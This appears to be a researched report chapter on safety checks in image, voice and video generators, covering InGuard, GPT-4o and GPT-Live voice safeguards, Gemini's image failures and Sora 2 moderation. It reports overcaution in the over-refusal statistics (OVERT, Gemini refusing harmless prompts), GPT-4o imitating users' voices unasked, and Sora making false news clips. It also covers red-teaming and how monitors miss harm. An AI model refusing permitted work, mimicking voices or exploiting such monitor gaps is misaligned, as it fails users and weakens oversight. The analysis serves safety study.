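The researchers compared this system with conventional checks around the generator, a separate text classifier and a classifier for finished pictures. They used 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore, five protected cartoon characters and acceptable content. The safety rate is the share of requests that end in a safe picture or a block. Disturbance is measured on acceptable requests for which the unguarded picture was also safe. It is the share of those requests that the checks blocked or whose picture they noticeably altered.

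| Generator | Safety: no checks | Safety: around | Safety: inside | Disturbance: around | Disturbance: inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

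Safety was almost the same with inside and outside checks for four of the five generators, and 1.6 points higher with inside checks for FLUX. The main advantage of the inside checks was that they disturbed 57% to 74% fewer requests. Some of this came from better classification, since the text encoders in these generators are larger than the separate text classifier. But the researchers also adjusted the blocking thresholds for each generator when using inside checks, and used one fixed pair of thresholds for the outside checks. They did not test outside checks that rewrite a risky prompt instead of refusing it, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on working inside the generator.

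Changing the prompt's representation made only 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, so the system also needs the check during generation. That check was slightly less accurate than a check on the finished picture.

The inside checks add about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 371 million for the outside checks. When the later classifier stops a picture, it saves 50% to 56% of the generation steps. Acceptable requests still go through every step, and the researchers did not measure the total time or cost per request. For prompts of intermediate risk, the system must also run the text encoder again for each word. The saving could therefore be small or even negative on ordinary traffic, where few pictures need stopping.

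Anyone can download these five generators. *InGuard* adds its checks to the surrounding software without changing the model, so people who run a generator themselves can leave the checks out.

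## Unintended voices and live speech

While OpenAI was testing GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. In a clip published with OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), it shouts "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI described such cases as rare but did not publish a rate.

### How a model picks up the user's voice

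GPT-4o generates sound directly, predicting each piece from everything before it, so no separate program keeps its voice fixed. Instead, the model copies a short voice sample that the service puts in the system message, which is hidden from the user and given to the model before the conversation starts. Once the user has spoken, the model's input also contains the user's voice, and the model can copy that instead.

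Post-training teaches the model to answer in the preset voice when the user's turn ends. But in most recordings of speech, a person who is talking will most likely keep talking. If the end of a turn is unclear, the model may therefore continue the user's speech instead of replying to it. Any speech it generates in the user's voice then becomes part of its input and makes more of that voice likely. This explanation is an inference from the design, but it fits what testers saw. OpenAI linked some cases to short, often inaudible messages from the user, and TechRadar's *It's not an echo* reported that noisy input had triggered the imitation.

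ChatGPT's first voice mode could not copy a user's voice. As OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains, a separate program read the answers aloud, and that program received only text. This design also made conversation slow and stilted.

### The safeguards of 2024

OpenAI responded by using the voice from the system message in every post-training example of a good spoken answer, which makes imitations rarer. The product offered only preset voices that OpenAI had created with actors. The company also built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset while the model is speaking. If the voices do not match, the service blocks the output and ends the conversation, which limits how long an imitation lasts. OpenAI acknowledged that the model itself still had the weakness.

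In the 2024 tests, the classifier's precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, and its recall was 1.0 in both. The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model copied a voice from its input, and a variety of human voices. OpenAI did not publish the number of samples, which limits what readers can conclude from the perfect recall. By the earlier rule of thumb, a classifier that caught all of 300 imitations could still have a true miss rate of 1%.

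The precision figures are a poor guide to real calls, where imitations are much rarer than in the test. If half of the test conversations contained an imitation, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier also flagged about 4% of the normal ones. At that error rate, if one real conversation in 10,000 contained an imitation, more than 99% of the calls it cut off would be normal. OpenAI admitted that the check disconnected more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. It found differences between languages by running the classifier on recordings from its red-teamers.

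More than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o from March to June 2024. They worked in four phases:

| Phase | Red-teamers | Model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved measures | Multiple exchanges |
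| 4 | 65 | Final candidates in the iPhone app | Multiple exchanges in real time |

OpenAI used their findings to build repeatable tests. In one, the finished model correctly refused 98% of requests to identify someone by voice, up from 83% in an early version. It still refused 17% of permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation.

For other tests, OpenAI used a speech synthesiser to read existing written prompts aloud. For the main comparison, the web version of the system card gives the model scores of 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers in text and 1.0 in audio, while the PDF gives 0.95 and 0.93. Both sets of scores show that safety training on text carried over well to clean synthetic speech. Real calls are less clean, and testers saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its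 measures against these problems were still at an early stage.

### Checking speech while it plays

Until July 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode relied on a GPT-4o-era model (Willison, 2026), which waited for a silence before it answered. OpenAI then introduced GPT-Live, which is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or murmur agreement, and it passes harder questions to a text model while the conversation continues.

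*Moshi* (2024), a speech model from the research lab Kyutai, is a public precedent for the design. It models its own speech and the user's as two parallel streams, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), and represents sound at 12.5 steps per second, or 80 milliseconds per step. In practice, it responds in about 200 milliseconds. Separate streams mark which speech is the model's own, which should make the model less likely to continue the user's sentence by mistake. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-Live represents speech this way.

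Checks around GPT-Live examine both the user's and the model's speech during the conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), they can steer the answer in a safer direction, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. This range of responses matters because false alarms are more disruptive in a call than in an image service. Ending a call over a misheard word could cut off someone who is asking for help, so a service needs stronger evidence to end a call than to steer an answer.

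Live speech, unlike a finished picture, reaches the user before all the checks have finished. People speak about 150 words a minute, so if a check needs one second of speech and another 0.3 seconds to run, the user hears about three words before the service can act. Delaying all speech by 1.3 seconds would prevent this, but that is about four times GPT-4o's average response time in 2024. The service also cannot take back a spoken sentence, while a chat window can at least remove text from the screen.

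In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe the strict timing that live speech requires. Every frame of audio has to arrive on schedule, because any delay can become an audible pause. They therefore gave the audio its own fast path and moved slower work off it. This keeps the conversation smooth, but a check that runs in parallel with the audio can only react to speech already on its way to the user.

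Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure are also still built for conversations divided into turns. GPT-Live does not produce turns, so a server has to construct them from partial transcripts and timing. The newest message stays provisional, and its words, timing and even speaker can change as more speech arrives. Finalising messages too early fragments the record, while waiting too long delays everything that depends on the transcript. A safety check likewise has to either use uncertain text or run late. Uberti and Malkani do not say which version of the transcript the safety checks use.

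A guard can gain time by predicting where an answer is heading, as Anthropic's guards do for text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests this approach with a text guard called StreamGuard. Unlike some streaming guards, StreamGuard does not need training examples that mark where an answer becomes unsafe. On a test of streamed answers, it intervened in time more often and missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable guard trained on such examples. A voice service could apply the same method to a running transcript, although transcription errors would affect the forecast.

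Before launch, OpenAI ran GPT-Live silently on a small but growing share of real voice sessions, while users heard only the old system. Uberti and Malkani describe this as a test of speed and reliability. The test revealed overloaded components, and faults that appeared only in long calls or after a reconnection. This kind of test cannot measure how people respond to the new model, because they never hear it. For text, OpenAI also replays old conversations to look for harmful behaviour.

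### Tests on real and synthetic speech

OpenAI built two sets of voice prompts for GPT-Live. The first uses recordings of voice conversations that users had agreed to share, processed to reduce personal information. It includes ambiguous requests, long conversations and people who keep pushing for a forbidden answer. For the second, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies and had software read them aloud. This set can cover rare situations that the recordings might miss, but its prompts are more clear-cut than those in the first set.

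Both sets are deliberately difficult, so the scores do not describe ordinary use. Each pair below gives the score of the previous voice model and then that of its GPT-Live successor, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Category | Real speech: main model | Real speech: mini | Synthetic speech: main model | Synthetic speech: mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
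| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
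| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The new models scored higher in every category of the synthetic test, but the results on real speech were mixed. The main model's score for emotional reliance, which covers users' emotional dependence on the model, fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The mini model's score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI reports that neither decline is statistically significant.

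That does not rule out a real decline, because a small test can easily miss one, and OpenAI does not give the number of prompts. If the test compared two independent sets of answers, the larger decline, from 0.88 to 0.82 for emotional reliance, would become significant at about 270 prompts per model. The decline from 0.97 to 0.95 for sexual content would need about 740. The real-speech test also favours the new models, since OpenAI built it around cases that the old ones handled badly.

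The main model's score on emotional reliance rose by 0.19 on synthetic speech but fell by 0.06 on real speech. Dependence tends to develop over a long relationship, which a single synthetic prompt cannot reproduce. OpenAI warns that success on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use, and says it will keep monitoring emotional reliance after launch.

Neither test isolates the voice model, because GPT-Live could pass questions to GPT-5.5 during the tests, as it does in the product. Some of the large improvement on illicit behaviour may therefore come from GPT-5.5. The card also has no over-refusal score, although the 2024 card had one. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own earlier voice models.

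OpenAI first red-teamed a version of GPT-Live with no safety training. The results showed which problems needed work, and OpenAI ran two more rounds as it improved the safeguards. Internal and outside testers, working in several languages, tried childlike voices, impersonation, scams and distorted audio, among other things. OpenAI then concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model already complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation before any safety training, which was a change from 2024, but the company published no figures for either.

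The testers worked without the checks that surround the model in the product, so their results apply to the model's training and don't show whether the live checks react in time. Emotional reliance, one of OpenAI's three priorities, still had the lowest score of any category on real speech for both new models, although OpenAI concluded from the later rounds that its fixes were robust.

Custom voices complicate the original safeguard. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live to developers with a wider choice of voices, and businesses can request their own, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A voice check then has to account for which voice each customer may use, and someone has to confirm that the person who supplied the voice agreed to its use. Consent to the use of a person's likeness is also a central problem in video generation.

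### What a transcript leaves out

In 2024 OpenAI's moderation classifier worked on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's. Only a few checks examined the sound itself, including the voice classifier and a filter for music. A transcript doesn't show when the model answers in the user's own voice. According to *Moshi*, converting speech to text also loses emotion and non-speech sounds, and dividing it into turns leaves out interruptions and overlapping speech.

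*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when only the sound of a request makes it risky. In one example, either an adult or a child asks, in the same words, how to drill holes in a wall. In other requests, the speaker slurs their words or sounds angry, or a child is audible in the background. A language model and a human reviewer first confirmed that each transcript was harmless on its own, so a guard that read only transcripts would have no basis for intervening.

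The developer version of GPT-4o's audio model answered every request in a child's voice as if an adult had asked. To find out why models fail, the researchers also asked them directly about the sound, for example whether the speaker was a child, and tried the requests again with the missing fact written out. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced these results:

| Cue | Recognised the cue when asked | Responded to the cue in the audio | Responded to the cue in writing |
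|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

For the two cues involving children, the model usually detected the child and could usually respond appropriately, but it often didn't adjust its answer after detecting the child. With anger, the model seldom tried to calm the speaker even when the text mentioned the anger. An answer counted only if it named the cue, so some generally cautious answers received no credit. On the other hand, every request included a reminder that the speaker's voice and surroundings might matter, which ordinary users do not supply.

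*VoxSafeBench* partly supports OpenAI's finding that safety training on text carries over to speech. Most models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in writing. But testing only refusals would miss a failure that Gemini 3 Pro showed more often in speech. When a request contained secrets such as account numbers or passwords, the model repeated them in 23.9% of written tests and 77.7% of tests with clean speech.

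Most of the speech in *VoxSafeBench* was synthetic, which let the researchers change the voice while keeping the words the same. To check whether synthetic speech distorted the results, they had three adults record some of the scripts. Scores for anger, background sounds and privacy changed by at most 3.2 percentage points on average. They did not repeat the tests of children's voices or slurred speech with human recordings, so those results are less certain. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also used synthetic children's voices for its child-safety test, to avoid the ethical problems of recording children.

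A separate classifier might close the gap between heard and written cues by detecting a child's voice and adding that fact to the text the model receives. If it misjudged an adult with a high voice, that person could receive answers meant for a child. The service would also have to infer personal traits from a voice, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be cautious about such inferences, refusing to guess a speaker's intelligence or religion and giving only hedged answers about accents.

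Developers also need better ways to grade spoken answers. A transcript does not show whether an answer to a distressed caller sounded kind or mocking, so a grader has to judge the sound too. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tested audio models as graders and found several ways they fail to reason properly about tone, though its tests relied mainly on synthetic speech. The paper warns that better judges of tone could help developers build more considerate voice assistants, but also more manipulative ones.

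## Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini. Within three weeks, Gizmodo (2024) reported, people were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. These failures occurred without adversarial prompts, and a filter for violence or nudity would not have caught them.

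### Google's explanation

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gave Google's account the next day. Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may not want to see people of only one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

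Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He did not explain how the tuning worked, why the model became more cautious or how often either fault occurred.

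### The skew that Google tried to correct

A prompt such as "a lawyer" does not specify sex, age or race, so the generator fills them in from patterns in its training pictures. If most lawyers in those pictures are white men, most generated lawyers probably will be too. The generator can exaggerate the pattern if it favours typical pictures.

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured this skew in three generators, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast. They wrote 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, generated 100 portraits from each, and compared the apparent race of the people shown with US census data. For occupations, Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20%. It also under-represented Black people on every prompt where their census share was above 5%.

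To express the whole gap as one number, the researchers used the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |share in the images − share in the census|

where the sum runs over the racial groups. Imagen 4 Fast averaged 0.31, which means that about 31% of its portraits would have to show someone of a different group to match the census. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was further away, at 0.45, but it drew too few white people by the same standard.

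The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled race in these portraits. Its labels agreed with those of two human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other, except on Hispanic people. It tended to label as Hispanic some faces that the raters considered white, so the true excess of white people may be larger than 20%. Mucher and colleagues do not recommend that generators aim to match the census. Only 5% of American lawyers are Black, and children who saw images matching this figure would still learn that lawyers are rarely Black.

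### How a general correction fails

One simple correction is to add a request for diversity to every prompt. Google has not said that Gemini worked this way, but the method shows how a correction for "a lawyer" can ruin a historical picture:

1. A user asks for the Founding Fathers of the United States.
2. The correction adds a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups" without checking whether history already determines who should appear.
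3. The generator now has an explicit instruction to vary race. The fact that the Founding Fathers were white men is only implicit in their name, so the explicit instruction tends to win.
4. The safety checks look for forbidden content and find none, so the service delivers the false picture.

A specific prompt can fail in the same way. If the user asks for a white veterinarian and the correction adds an instruction to show people of various races, the two instructions conflict. If a separate check flags any mention of race, the service may refuse the request.

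Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested such instructions on 756 groups of people from real historical events. They used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders took part and which was most common, then compared this record with the faces in the generated pictures. These are the results on race for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, with one of the two instructions they tried:

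| Prompt | Accuracy on the largest group | Accuracy on which groups appear | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Instruction plus facts recalled by a language model | 80.0% | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The last column converts the published percentages into numbers of groups, out of the seven that the face classifier distinguishes. The five-point fall in the first measure is more serious than it looks, because a picture that shows the wrong group as the largest still scores 71% for getting the other five groups right. The pictures also showed too many groups even without any instruction, although errors by the face classifier may explain some of that.

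Supplying the facts repaired the damage. A correction can therefore work if something checks first what the prompt already determines.

### Tests that would have exposed the fault

A developer can find this fault by pairing prompts where variety is wanted with similar prompts where it would be false:

| Variety wanted | Variety false | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person walking a dog | A white veterinarian with a dog | The user's words |
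| A farmer | A medieval European farmer | Time and place |
| A politician | The Founding Fathers | Who the people were |
| A religious leader | A pope | The rules of the office |

The developer needs both sets of prompts. A correction that always adds variety would have scored highly on the left-hand prompts alone, and the right-hand prompts alone would have favoured a generator with no correction. To find unequal refusals, the developer also needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name, such as a Black teacher and a white teacher in the same classroom.

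*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a small benchmark with 20 prompts that leave sex and race open, 20 that determine sex and 20 that determine race. The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt and scored which groups appeared. If a prompt for a farmer produces only men, recall for gender is 50%, because women are missing. If a prompt for a pope produces both men and women, precision for gender is 50%, because only one of the two groups shown fits the prompt.

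Nearly all the generators had high precision, but many had low recall, including Google's Imagen 3. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range of people but also got more of the fixed prompts wrong. It still had the best combined score for precision and recall, so a developer who looked only at that score could miss a fault like Gemini's.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Varying sex and race at random increased recall but lowered precision. They got the best results on both measures by having a language model determine what each prompt left unspecified and rewrite the prompt accordingly.

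Such benchmarks still need someone to decide what is historically true. DivBench assigns a race to Roman legionaries, although Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and the Near East. *Synthetic History* (2025), a study of how generators depict the past, could not establish a factual baseline for all its periods and activities, so it used a language model's estimates to look only for large errors.

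Removing the correction would not make specific prompts reliable either. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each scene, one that left a trait open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. They kept 1,831 scenes in which the Chinese model Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. In the scenes where it always drew the stereotype when the trait was left open, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for a woman working as a mover, it drew a man in every sampled picture.

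### The feature's return

Google began restoring images of people in late August 2024, six months after the pause, with the newer Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* describes early access for paying subscribers only, starting in English. Gemini would not generate photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google mentioned better test sets and red-teaming but gave no results.

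Google's later model cards, which are short accounts of a model's abilities and tests, do not fill this gap. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that a team independent of the developers tested representation, but it does not report the results. Three later cards, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), give no figures for representation or unjustified refusals. All three recommend the models for "historically accurate scenes" but list factuality as a weakness.

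Google does report on unjustified refusals for its text models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* compares the model with its predecessor on borderline prompts, and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says unjustified refusals remained low. But these cards give only changes from one model to the next, so readers cannot tell how often either model wrongly refuses.

### Measuring over-refusal

Outside researchers have measured over-refusal in image generators directly. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,600 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the video game Minecraft. They started mainly with prompts that text models tend to refuse and had a language model turn them into requests for pictures. The same model removed prompts that were actually harmful. People checked 100 prompts from each of nine categories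 and found that at least 92% of those the model had passed as harmless were harmless. The researchers then kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused.

They also wrote harmful counterparts, because a generator that never refuses would otherwise get a perfect score. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the service refused or delivered a harmless picture. The main test used 1,800 harmless and 1,785 harmful prompts, with a smaller sample for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT:

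| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Across services and categories, safer handling of harmful prompts usually came with more refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT images showed the same pattern. But the trade-off is not fixed, since the developer version of DALL·E 3 did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX on both measures. The large gap between that version and the one in ChatGPT probably comes from ChatGPT's stricter filtering.

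Rewriting prompts reduced refusals, often by changing the request. For prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to cause refusals, so their refusal rates do not describe ordinary use. OVERT also does not compare requests that differ only in the group they name, so it could miss the unequal refusals that people reported in Gemini.

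More recent models still differ widely in how often they return no picture. On the *IMPLICIT-Bench* prompts that left the trait unspecified, Google's Nano Banana 2, another name for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, returned no picture 21.2% of the time, against 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Most of the missing pictures were for prompts about race, religion or profession. Some may have been technical failures, and the researchers had selected scenes that evoke stereotypes, but the difference is still large. GPT Image 2 also refuses some harmless requests. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive storytelling, it refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

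### Political bias, poor testing and the risk of retreat

Some critics saw Gemini's pictures as political. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the pictures often downplayed or ignored white people. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported that other critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while more sympathetic observers saw an honest but flawed attempt to show variety.

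The reported refusals are the strongest evidence of bias, because a service that draws one group on request but not another treats them unequally, whatever its developers intended. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024). Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse images of any group, and the pictures alone are not enough to establish what Google intended.

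Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch procedures, robust evaluations and red-teaming. The view that Google tested too little is persuasive, since users found the faults within three weeks and a few dozen paired prompts would probably have revealed them. This view is compatible with the complaint about bias, because a company tests for the faults that worry it. Raghavan said that Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people but overlooked cases where showing a range was wrong.

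People who study skewed depictions also had reason to fear the reaction, because Google could have ended the embarrassment by removing the correction and leaving the original skew in place. Academic work on the problem continued, but it is harder to tell what companies did. Later tests found too little variety in images from Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 Fast. Those tests did not include Imagen 2, the model behind the paused feature, so they cannot show whether Google backed away from the correction.

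American law may also discourage corrections. Mucher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and that a public body might be unlawfully compelling speech if it required AI companies to meet demographic targets. They therefore designed their audit to report how far a generator's output departs from census figures, and they leave schools and other buyers to decide what they want.

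## Sora 2 and realistic video

Realistic video can make it look as if a real person did something they never did. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, along with an iPhone app where people could put themselves and their friends into clips and share them in a public feed. Within weeks, OpenAI changed several of its rules in response to complaints from families, studios and actors.

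### What video adds to moderation

A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If an image classifier wrongly flagged one acceptable frame in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 21% of acceptable clips (1 − 0.999^240). Neighbouring frames look alike, so the mistakes would cluster and the real share would be lower, but a threshold that works for single images can still be too sensitive for video. Checking only a sample of frames takes less compute and causes fewer false alarms, but it can miss brief events. A service that checks one frame per second has a one-in-four chance of seeing something that lasts a quarter of a second.

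Even a check of every frame can fail if the harm lies in the motion. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) examines checkers that ignore the order of frames, for which:

score(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = score(the same frames in any other order)

A checker that scores each frame separately and takes the average or the maximum ignores the order of the frames. Suppose one clip shows a man helping someone up from the floor, and another shows him pushing the person down. The second clip could contain almost the same frames in reverse, so the checker would give both clips nearly the same score and no threshold could reliably separate them. The paper proves the general result and finds that a common kind of whole-video checker has the same weakness, while a judge that follows the sequence can still recognise the harm. The researchers did not test any live service, and OpenAI has not said how well its own monitor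 follows motion.

Sound can also change the meaning of a clip. Harmless footage of a newsreader at a desk becomes harmful if she announces an invented election fraud. Harm can also depend on who the clip shows. A clip of a woman dancing drunkenly on a table may be a joke if she is imaginary or has agreed to it, but an attack if she is a local schoolteacher who has not. The two clips could look identical, so a classifier cannot tell which is harmful from the video alone.

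### The launch safeguards

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks before and after generation. Classifiers could block a prompt before the model ran. Afterwards, CSAM classifiers and a reasoning monitor like the one for ChatGPT's images checked video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. Transcripts leave out tone and non-speech sounds, as they do with live voice. According to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI also blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works.

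OpenAI built a consent system called cameos, later renamed characters, to control the use of people's faces and voices. Michigan Public reported that users recorded their own likeness and decided whether everyone, chosen friends or nobody else could use it. They could withdraw permission at any time, and they could see, delete or report any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. Extra classifiers checked these videos for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

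With cameos, the service could look up whether a person had agreed to appear instead of inferring it from the picture. This worked only for people who had enrolled, so OpenAI tried to prevent videos of anyone else by restricting what users could upload or request. At launch, it accepted no video uploads, restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people, and blocked requests for public figures. These rules would have made it hard to depict a private stranger, because the model would have had no picture of the stranger to work from. But deleting a video from Sora did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

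OpenAI relaxed the upload rule on 23 March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that the people shown had consented. This declaration is weaker evidence of consent than a cameo, because it comes from the person who wants the video, and the person shown may never find out. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with characters.

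OpenAI also used stricter thresholds for users it believed were under 18, and for any upload or cameo that seemed to show a minor. It applied its rules for teenagers to the whole public feed, whatever the viewer's age. Adults could not start private conversations with teenagers, and parents could turn off messaging for their children.

### How OpenAI tested the checks

OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts through red-teaming and gave them to a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, one not trained to refuse requests. It graded the resulting videos and measured how many the production checks would have blocked. A model that refused most of the prompts would have produced too few forbidden videos to test the checks properly.

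| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Acceptable videos passed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Adult nudity and sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The first column is recall. The checks missed 3 in 1,000 unsafe videos about self-harm but 49 in 1,000 violent ones. They also blocked 5.4% of the acceptable videos about self-harm, the highest share in any category, which suggests that OpenAI set a stricter threshold for self-harm. For sexual content, the checks missed a smaller share of unsafe videos and blocked a smaller share of acceptable ones when the video used a real person's likeness, perhaps because of the extra classifiers.

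These percentages describe the checks on finished videos. In the real service, prompt filters would have stopped some of these requests earlier, so the complete system may have blocked more. However, OpenAI used its red-teamers' findings to tune its filters and thresholds. If it tuned them on the same prompts it used for the test, the scores would be too high for new prompts. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the two sets apart. It also does not report the number of videos per category, so readers cannot calculate margins of error.

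Red-teamers also tried to obtain videos about criminal wrongdoing and to break the rules on youth safety and likeness. OpenAI published no separate scores for criminal wrongdoing or youth safety, and it covered likeness only in sexual content. It reported no results for fake news broadcasts, dead public figures or copyrighted characters, which caused much of the trouble after launch.

### False news

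*OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes a NewsGuard test from two weeks after the launch. Analysts took the 20 false claims that had spread online most recently, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora's rules excluded such people. They typed each claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other wordings.

Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts. The subjects included a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott of the Super Bowl. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval for the overall 80% rate is wide, from about 58% to 92%, but even the lower end is far above the failure rates in OpenAI's test.

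The two results use different definitions of failure, as was also the case with NewsGuard's later tests of ChatGPT's images. OpenAI's closest category was political persuasion, which would not obviously include a false story about a soft-drink company. To detect such a story, a classifier would also need accurate information about what had happened.

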